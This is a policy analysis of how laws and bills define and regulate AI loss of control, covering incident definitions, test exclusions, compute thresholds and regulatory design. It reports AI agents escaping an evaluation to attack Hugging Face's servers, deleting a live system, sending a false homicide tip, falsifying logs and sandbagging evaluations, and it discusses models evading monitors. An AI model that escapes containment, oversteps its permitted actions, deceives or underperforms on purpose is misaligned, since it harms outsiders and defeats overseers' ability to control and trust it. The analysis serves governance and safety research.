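The word "intended" in the Kill Switch Act refers to the intent of the machine's makers, who can testify about it, rather than the intent of the machine. But people who delegate a task rarely have a specific intention about each step. The chess programmers in Scherer's example wanted moves they had not thought of. If every intermediate aim counts as a goal, an agent that decides to compare train fares before booking a flight has acquired a goal that nobody intended. If only ultimate aims count, even the Hugging Face attack might fall outside the definition, since the agents were still trying to pass their assigned tasks.

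Developers would also choose how to describe what they intended. A company facing a shutdown order has a strong incentive to say that it intended the system to "complete the task by effective means", which covers almost anything. A written statement of the goals and limits, filed before the system goes to work, would give a court firmer evidence than the company's recollection. The bill does not require one. Its trigger for concealment also applies the word "intention" to the AI system itself, which brings back the problem that the rest of the wording avoids.

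The American agencies' term "uninstructed" is easier to check, because instructions leave a record. It deliberately excludes hijacked agents. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from prompt injection, or from deliberate sabotage of the model, as instructed, so an incident caused primarily by such an attack is not a control incident. The National Law Review describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This distinction makes sense for engineers, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions needs different repairs from one that exceeds its orders by itself, but it is less sensible from the viewpoint of a company that has lost its customer records. "Control incident" is also an odd name for a category that excludes agents controlled by criminals.

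The exclusion is harder to apply when agents instruct one another. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach received work from a coordinating agent that the operator had not directed. If the coordinating agent counts as an "adversarial source", the others were following its instructions, and only the coordinator's own actions count as part of the incident. The agencies surely did not mean this, since their definition expressly includes incidents involving several agents. Limiting adversarial sources to people, or to systems that people control, would resolve the problem.

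"Implicit" limits raise a problem of fair notice. Neither Anthropic's instructions before the false tip nor AISI's before its incident expressly ruled out what the agents did. Both operators would have forbidden the behaviour if they had thought of it, so a definition restricted to written rules would miss incidents that operators failed to foresee. That is reason enough to include breaches of implicit limits in a voluntary incident log. But if a penalty depended on an implicit limit, the developer could fairly object that nobody had stated it in advance. This objection may matter sooner than the document's status suggests, because the National Law Review expects the definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

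An appendix to the EU Code contains a better standard for such cases. It lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous, and defines this to include acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that similarly situated persons would have. Like SB 53's test, this standard compares the model with people, but it refers to reasonable conduct and does not require a guilty mind. Courts routinely apply that kind of standard in negligence cases. It would cover the homicide tip, since a person in the model's position should not invent a witness statement, and nobody would have to decide what the model believed. However, the Code treats lawlessness only as something for developers to consider when they assess risks.

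### Behaviour in tests

Excluding tests makes sense. Red-teamers try to make a model resist shutdown so that its developer can fix the fault, and if every success triggered a government emergency, companies would have a motive to look less hard for faults. The exclusion in SB 53 covers only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion would probably not protect the company if its agents falsified logs during the test.

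The exclusion in the Kill Switch Act is much wider. Anadolu Agency describes OpenAI's disclosure of the breach as the bill's immediate catalyst, but notes that the breach might not have triggered the proposed law because it arose in an evaluation. The German broadcaster DW wrote that, in the same event, OpenAI had lost control. The bill's text is stamped 13 July 2026, two days after the attack began and before OpenAI disclosed it, so the drafters had probably settled the exclusion without this case in mind.

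A government lawyer's only remaining argument would be that the breach was not red-teaming, because the bill's definition requires a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which does not have to take place in a controlled environment. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this leaves out models still in internal testing, including one of those involved in the breach. However, the Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

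A fairly simple repair would be to end the exclusion where a test affects a person or computer system that is not part of it. The exclusion would still cover a model that sabotages a mock shutdown switch, but not one that attacks a stranger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would issue orders under the bill, has already co-written a definition that includes evaluations.

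### Degrees of loss of control

Each of these texts sets a single threshold, which an event either meets or does not. An expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called loss of control "poorly defined to date" and said it covered a very wide spectrum. A chatbot that gets round one of its safeguards is technically an example, and so is a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and acquires resources around the world. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar range, from a model that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to a gradual decline in human influence.

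Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* complains that the term appears in SB 53, the EU Code and a Senate bill without a shared understanding of what it denotes. The organisation, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has proposed three bands. As Bollinger and colleagues summarise them:

- Deviation causes harm, but too little to have consequences at the national level.
- Bounded loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
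- Strict loss of control is permanent and of the greatest possible severity.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 built on similar logic.

A court could probably tell a deviation from a bounded loss of control by hearing evidence about the damage and how long containment took, much as it does after an oil spill. But every known incident falls at the bottom of Apollo's scale. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. That is a deviation at most. The Hugging Face breach ranks no higher, because the scale measures damage and not how close an event came to something worse, although 700 agents that cooperate in an attack are surely more worrying than one that deletes too much.

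The top band, permanent loss of control, is of no use in court, because if a judge could still order someone to switch the system off and expect it to happen, the loss would not be permanent. Bollinger and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which operators check an agent's work less and less carefully and end up handing over decisions they never meant to give away. This might well meet the EU's definition, since people would have lost the ability to direct the system, but a court would have no single act to judge and no day on which the loss happened.

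In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the danger before any incident occurs. They borrowed from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act and weak supervision. Their 29 tests cover 13 aspects of a model's behaviour and produce separate scores for misaligned motive (M), harmful capability (C) and evasion of monitoring (E). The overall score is the product, M × C × E, so a low value for any factor lowers the result. For instance, a model that scored 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 would get 0.04. If its evasion score rose to 0.5, it would get 0.20.

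The researchers then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and a second model monitoring it did not notice. The scores predicted the models' average failure rates well, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which are unlikely to be independent. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

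The test was also somewhat circular. Huang and colleagues built each scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion that their framework already measured, so it is unsurprising that the scores had some predictive power. Multiplying the scores also makes a model that causes harm openly appear low-risk. Anthropic's model, for example, did not need to hide the false homicide tip, because nobody was watching.

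No court could find a company liable on such a score alone, because the score describes what a model tends to do in simulations, and a court has to decide whether a particular event took place and who was responsible for it. The score could still be useful evidence. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable and material risks, and a developer that saw a high score before releasing a model would struggle to claim that the result was unforeseeable.

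California's legislators expected at least some of their definitions to become outdated. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". That term currently means a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a robot could easily run on a model trained with fewer. The same act's whistleblower protections omit this threshold. There, the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a critical safety incident with reference to any "foundation model", with no minimum amount of computing.

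## How can rules be set when the risk is uncertain?

A technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

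AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that models can spread rapidly. Developers therefore know unusually little at the start, and if they publish a model's parameters, they can do very little about what they learn later. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. By that standard, a rule that a legislature can repeal is a better choice than publishing a model that nobody can recall.

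### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

The precautionary principle allows regulators to act before harm is proven. Governments adopted a mild version at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they go ahead with it.

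The stronger version gives a definite answer, but it ignores the harm that delay can do. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper by a former US under secretary for science, lists faster drug discovery, more accurate diagnosis and better weather forecasts among AI's existing benefits. If delay also causes deaths, a regulator who requires proof of harmlessness cannot approve either the technology or a ban on it.

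Cost-benefit analysis puts both sides into the same unit. A rule is worth adopting if

p × r × L > C

where p is the annual probability of a catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the rule removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the rule's annual cost. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year, including the benefits it delays, and halves the probability of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on p.

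| Annual probability without the rule | Expected annual loss without the rule | Loss the rule avoids | Net benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | −$5 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $50 billion | +$40 billion |

The rule breaks even at a probability of 0.2%. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% should therefore oppose the rule, and someone who puts it at 1% should support the rule, even if they agree about everything else.

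When experts disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, the method of averaging their estimates can decide whether a rule passes, and averaging cannot show which expert is right. The ordinary mean of the three estimates is 0.37%, so the rule passes, but the highest estimate supplies 90% of that figure. The geometric mean, an alternative for numbers that differ by factors of ten, is 0.1%, so the rule fails.

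Some measures are cheap enough to be justified whichever expert is right. A reporting duty that costs $20 million a year and removes only a twentieth of the risk breaks even at a risk of 0.004%, so all three experts should accept it. Measures that produce evidence are also valuable. If the three estimates are equally likely to be right, adopting the costly rule straight away has an expected net benefit of $8.5 billion a year. A legislature that could first find out which estimate was right would adopt the rule only at 1%, raising the expected net benefit to $13.3 billion. The knowledge would therefore be worth almost $5 billion a year. No real test provides that certainty, but even partial knowledge could justify a large testing budget. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly concludes that reducing uncertainty is, for now, arguably the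 chief task of regulation.

The case for precaution is strongest when the loss would be permanent. Human extinction has no agreed price, and if the loss is treated as unlimited, any rule that removes some of the risk passes a cost-benefit test, however small the probability of catastrophe. This is a good reason to give irreversible losses extra weight, but the amount of risk a rule removes still matters, because a rule that removes none is worthless no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be.

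### Precise rules and broad standards

A legislature that decides to act must also choose how specific its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit of 70 miles an hour with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". The speed limit is a rule, so drivers know in advance what it permits, and a camera can check whether they comply. The duty is a standard, which the paper calls a principle. Drivers interpret it themselves, and an official or a court decides later whether they did so correctly. An AI rule might require a developer to follow a particular test protocol before release, whereas a standard might require only that the system be "safe and secure".

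Rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but their writers must already know what conduct is safe. Rules also go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the letter of the law rather than its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if its developer is honest.

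Standards last longer and leave developers free to find better methods. But they are harder to enforce, can lead to arbitrary decisions, and make it less clear who is responsible if a permitted practice turns out to be unsafe.

The incident at AISI, the British testing institute, illustrates the choice between a specific rule and a general standard. A rule that hacking tests must run without internet access would have prevented the incident, but it would also have ruled out the open connection that AISI wanted. A standard of "adequate containment" would have allowed the connection, but AISI would have decided what was adequate using the same judgement that failed in the incident.

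Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, supervising developers closely, and making requirements more specific as regulators gain expertise. Some requirements, such as which categories of information a developer must report, can be rules from the start. For the rest, a developer might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

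American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and were considered too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology first, whereas in AI the companies know more than the regulators.

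They list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that more detailed rules might be better if some are wrong. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators who know too little to write good rules can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Checking an argument is usually easier than constructing one, but a regulator also has to know what the developer left out. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the period under review. Enforcing a standard through reviews limited by the company in this way would leave much of the judgement with the company.

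A standard should at least be written down. In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) claimed that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Yet according to Koonin, the president's executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators, and ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. If ARI is right, developers face the uncertainty of a broad standard without a text they could cite in court.

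### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment postpones the burdensome part of a rule until a test shows that it is needed. In the form Karnofsky (2024) describes, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. For example, X might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and Y might be an isolated computer system, constant monitoring and better protection against theft of the model. The developer tests for X at set intervals, and if a model is found to have X before Y is ready, the developer has to hold it back.

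People who disagree about the future can agree on such a commitment. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects to pay for little except the tests, while someone who expects it next year gets a promise of safeguards. In terms of the earlier calculation, most of the cost C arises only after evidence has raised the estimate of p. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

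A rule must take effect before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and scores can rise by 20 points between one test and the next. A rule triggered at 80% would sometimes take effect too late, so its duties should begin at 60% or lower. Nobody can know how large this margin should be without knowing how much scores can rise between tests.

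Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if regulation applied only once a model showed dangerous properties, companies would have an incentive to avoid investigating or disclosing them. A law can reduce this problem by requiring tests on a fixed schedule and letting outsiders run some of them. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on evaluations it recognises, may be harder to deal with. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that advanced models can do this.

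Even an accurate capability test is weak evidence of what a model tends to do. The agent that sent Philadelphia's police a false homicide tip needed only the ability to fill in a web form, which no sensible law would treat as a dangerous capability. A commitment meant to cover unwanted goals therefore also needs triggers based on conduct, such as an agent leaving its assigned task during a test.

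*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. AI models have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, so the post concludes that companies should pause now.

The post's conclusion is too hasty, because nobody made those promises, and "what looks like" deception could include many harmless errors. But the post is right that a trigger can seem alarming in advance and ordinary when it happens. If developers can revise their own commitments, they will be tempted to do so then. A statute that fixes the test in advance is harder to revise.

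### Coverage by compute, revenue, capability or company

Lawmakers also have to decide which developers a rule covers, and most have started with training compute. Maldonado compares the thresholds in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California, New York and Illinois, along with a draft bill in the US House, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

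Caputo (2025) explains that compute is a convenient guide because regulators can track the resources used for large training runs. They can then use scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance, to estimate roughly what the model will be able to do. This approach also places the burden on big companies that can afford it. Anderljung and colleagues likewise suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify models that could be dangerous, since many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They admitted that their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

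Compute is only a proxy for danger, however, and it has become a worse one. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has more time to work on each question. A training threshold does not count this extra computation because it happens during use. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

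How to count the compute used to train a model is also disputed. Companies use existing models to produce training data for new ones, and training runs sometimes crash and restart from an earlier point. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the compute used to produce that data and repeat that work counts towards the total. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training never ends. States that answered these questions differently could set the same compute threshold and still cover different models.

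Revenue is much easier to check, because auditors already check it. California reserves its strictest frontier rules for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is to develop. A company could spend billions on a powerful model, use it only internally and earn no revenue from it, and its agents could still escape from a test and attack someone else's servers.

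A capability threshold tracks the actual concern most closely. It would cover a small model that could break into hospital computer systems, but not a huge one that could only translate. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which properties matter and how to test for them. A capability threshold therefore works better for adding duties to developers the law already covers than for deciding which developers it covers.

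Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would regulate the company instead. Their sample trigger would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a sound product risky overnight.

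This approach covers risks that are not specific to one model, such as a stolen algorithm, a disloyal employee or careless use of agents inside the company. It also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying, and separately before any decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk.

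A company might try to avoid supervision by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. They say they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller companies. One of their suggestions is to combine the triggers, so that training a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or spending enough on research, brings the whole company under supervision. This would not cover a small firm that adapts a published model, but it would close the gaps left by o1-mini and by developers with no revenue.

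### How a compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ / gᵗ after t years. It reaches 10²⁵ when gᵗ = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g

| Annual efficiency gain (g) | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
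| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls below both the American and the European thresholds. A run of that size could match the capabilities of today's 10²⁶-FLOP runs in about two and a half years if g = 3, or in just over a year and a half if g = 6.

Estimates of g are imprecise. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That puts g at about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

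The true uncertainty is wider still, because the estimate measures how well models predict text, and the ability to hack or deceive may not improve at the same rate. Developers can also move computation from training to use, as OpenAI did with o1, so the training figure can fall faster than the total. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, reduces the computation needed to train the small model, but someone must first train the large one. The formula also assumes steady progress, but a single discovery could suddenly cut the computation required.

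The number of models above the compute threshold keeps growing. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, yet miss equally capable models trained with less compute.

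These two failures require opposite changes to the threshold. To keep covering a fixed level of danger, it has to fall by a factor of g each year, but to cover only the few most advanced models, it has to rise as companies build larger ones. Legislators therefore have to decide which of these they want. A model that can help an attacker shut down a power grid remains dangerous after better models appear, so a rule against misuse should cover any model with that capability. A rule meant to discover unfamiliar behaviour early should cover the most advanced models, because such behaviour is likely to appear there first. A company's research spending is a good guide to which models are most advanced but a poor guide to which have a given dangerous capability, because such capabilities become cheaper to reproduce every year.

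### Mismatched rules and limited reach

A rule can cover the right companies without reducing the harm it targets. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call this "regulatory mismatch" in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Their main example is an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four pathogens and named companies that were unlikely to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found much the same guidance on Wikipedia. They argue that if a model adds little to what anyone can look up, regulators may achieve more by controlling laboratories and the supply of materials.

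They compare the alarm with the one over synthetic biology around 2010, when people feared that amateurs would build viruses at home. That did not happen, at least for a time, but one false alarm is weak evidence about the next. Their evidence on chatbots is also about 2023 models, and the extra help a model gives has to be measured again as models improve. It is still worth asking whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. If the rule in the earlier example removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, its break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 2%, and even the most worried of the three experts should reject it.

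The mismatch argument is strongest against rules on misuse, because an attacker also needs materials, money or access that other laws can control. It is weaker against rules on autonomy. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the danger came from the developer's own experiment, so the developer was the obvious party to regulate.

Guha and colleagues also stress that regulators have to choose between goals. A licence may keep out reckless developers but also protect established companies from competition, a problem with approval regimes in general. They recommend starting with measures that give the government more information, such as adverse event reports, and warn against creating a new super-agency for AI.

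Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but doubts that they can restrain the development of more capable systems worldwide, because outsiders cannot easily verify what a computer is training, states tend to break burdensome agreements, and voters will not give up medical and economic benefits for long. A developer that disliked its supervisors could also move abroad or publish its model. He thinks that rules which slow Western developers without slowing others would amount to "strategic abdication".

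The largest training runs still need conspicuous investment, so Koonin partly overstates how easily AI research can be hidden. He says that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like running a weather forecast. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. As the compute needed for any fixed capability falls, his description will become more accurate for that capability, but not necessarily for the frontier.

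A domestic rule can also be worthwhile even if it changes nothing abroad. A duty to contain dangerous tests would protect people near an American laboratory whatever foreign laboratories did, and it need not slow research much. Koonin's objection is stronger against a limit on capability itself, because a foreign developer could build the same system and create the same danger.

He would still require American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a designated government body could inspect in confidence. He also sees merit in supervising developers continuously, as regulators do banks, with the power to demand safeguards. He wants stronger defences for critical infrastructure, public money for research into how models work internally, and narrow international agreements on the worst uses. Much of this, apart from his aim of keeping the United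 States at the frontier, would suit people who fear AI far more than he does. He warns that record-keeping duties can turn into "compliance theater", a risk that also applies to his own proposal.

### Keeping rules up to date

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It suits a rule based on guesswork, because supporters have to show after a few years that the rule has worked. The rate at which a compute threshold erodes suggests how long its term should be. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), it falls ninefold in two years and 243-fold in five, so a threshold with a five-year term would probably be obsolete long before its review.

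A useful law with an expiry date can lapse because legislators are deadlocked or distracted. The US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, when Congress did not renew it. Companies that expect a rule to expire also have less reason to invest in complying with it. It might be better to let only the numerical threshold expire and keep the basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, in force.

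Legislators can let an agency update the details of a rule without a new statute. Maldonado notes that the European Commission may amend the EU's thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, whereas California's law requires only an annual reassessment. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

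An agency can update a threshold faster than a legislature can, but it has to understand what it is measuring. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even expert updates can keep training compute useful as a measure if other methods now drive progress. An agency's priorities can also change with the government. Mehta gives an example from finance, where American regulators tightened their framework for designating systemically important institutions in 2023, then proposed a partial reversal in 2026. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence and explain each change would at least make a political reversal visible.

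Early-warning indicators are meant to help regulators decide when to act between scheduled reviews. Mehta adapts the idea from banking, where banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. One of his measures is "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach gets 5 × 10²⁴. If the developer connects it to more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, the result is eight times higher even though the model has not changed. A higher result brings stricter controls, such as network isolation, limits on the tools an agent may use and independent audits.

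The measure has two weaknesses. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry, so an older model's score falls when a more extreme one appears, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. Reach also depends on what the developer believes about its own defences. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated and would have scored close to zero. Mehta proposes a minimum reach score for highly capable models, but calls it small, and a small minimum would have given little warning.

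Mehta therefore does not rely on the slow-moving scores alone. Controls would tighten immediately after a dangerous result on a test agreed in advance, and a government coordinator would send reports to specialist groups that have responses prepared, such as cutting off network access. The scheme is still a proposal for a voluntary pilot, and he says that neither of the American agencies he has in mind for it can currently compel companies to report AI incidents.

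## What do current laws and bills require of developers?

The European Union and California already require the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. Bills in Congress would impose binding duties, but as of early December 2026 none had become law. All these approaches work least well when a model misbehaves before release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face.

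### The EU AI Act and its research exemptions

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that a model will cross it. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required the developer to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
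- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the EU market into line.

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. A developer that has signed the Code must send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must normally also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

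The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models, impose fines and require developers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it.

These powers apply to the market, and the Act leaves out much of what happens before a product gets there. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service. Under the Act's preamble, a developer may also use its own model for purely internal processes without taking on the duties for general-purpose models, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

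The exemptions have a sensible purpose, since a university group should not need a compliance department to train an experimental model, and a company cannot fully document an unfinished product. But they rest on the assumption that a model can't harm outsiders until someone sells it, and the Hugging Face breach showed that it can. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only to speed up its own research might never have to report to the Commission.

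The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run and expect developers to assess risks from then on. Signatories of the Code promise much the same. This helps the Commission when a developer plans to sell the model in Europe, because the developer will eventually have to account for what happened earlier, but it gives the Commission little power over a model that the developer does not release.

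The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic deliberately sent a model to randomly selected public websites, which looks like real-world testing, so the exemption would probably not apply. But OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a closed environment, so it could argue that the exemption covers the far more damaging attack on Hugging Face as a laboratory test that went wrong. It would make more sense for both this exemption and the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for tests to end once a test affects outsiders.

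### California and New York

Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, points out that several American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they set risk thresholds, test their models, protect them from theft and respond to incidents. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The state does not set the thresholds, so a developer whose framework commits it to little can easily comply.

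SB 53 covers internal use, which the EU largely exempts. The developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office sees only the company's own assessments, so a company that assessed its risks carelessly would send a reassuring summary.

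California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue a company that violates these requirements, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run.

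New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban and relies on published frameworks and reports. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

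A report filed within 72 hours will often be incomplete, since investigators need longer to read thousands of agent transcripts. But if an agent has left stolen passwords or malicious code where other agents can find them, that report is still much more useful than one that arrives after 15 days.

### Washington's voluntary system

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

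The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the review could fail: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow for regulating self-directed behaviour because they concern what a model can do in cyberspace, not whether it stays within its instructions.

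In late September, AI executives signed the White House Accord, a set of safety commitments. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", which means courts cannot enforce it.

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In mid-October its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary and one of its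 vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

No federal reporting law backs the warning. Clayton implied this on 17 October, when he cited Anthropic's false visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering making reporting mandatory (MeriTalk, 2026). The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. Stan counts from the adoption of the charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027.

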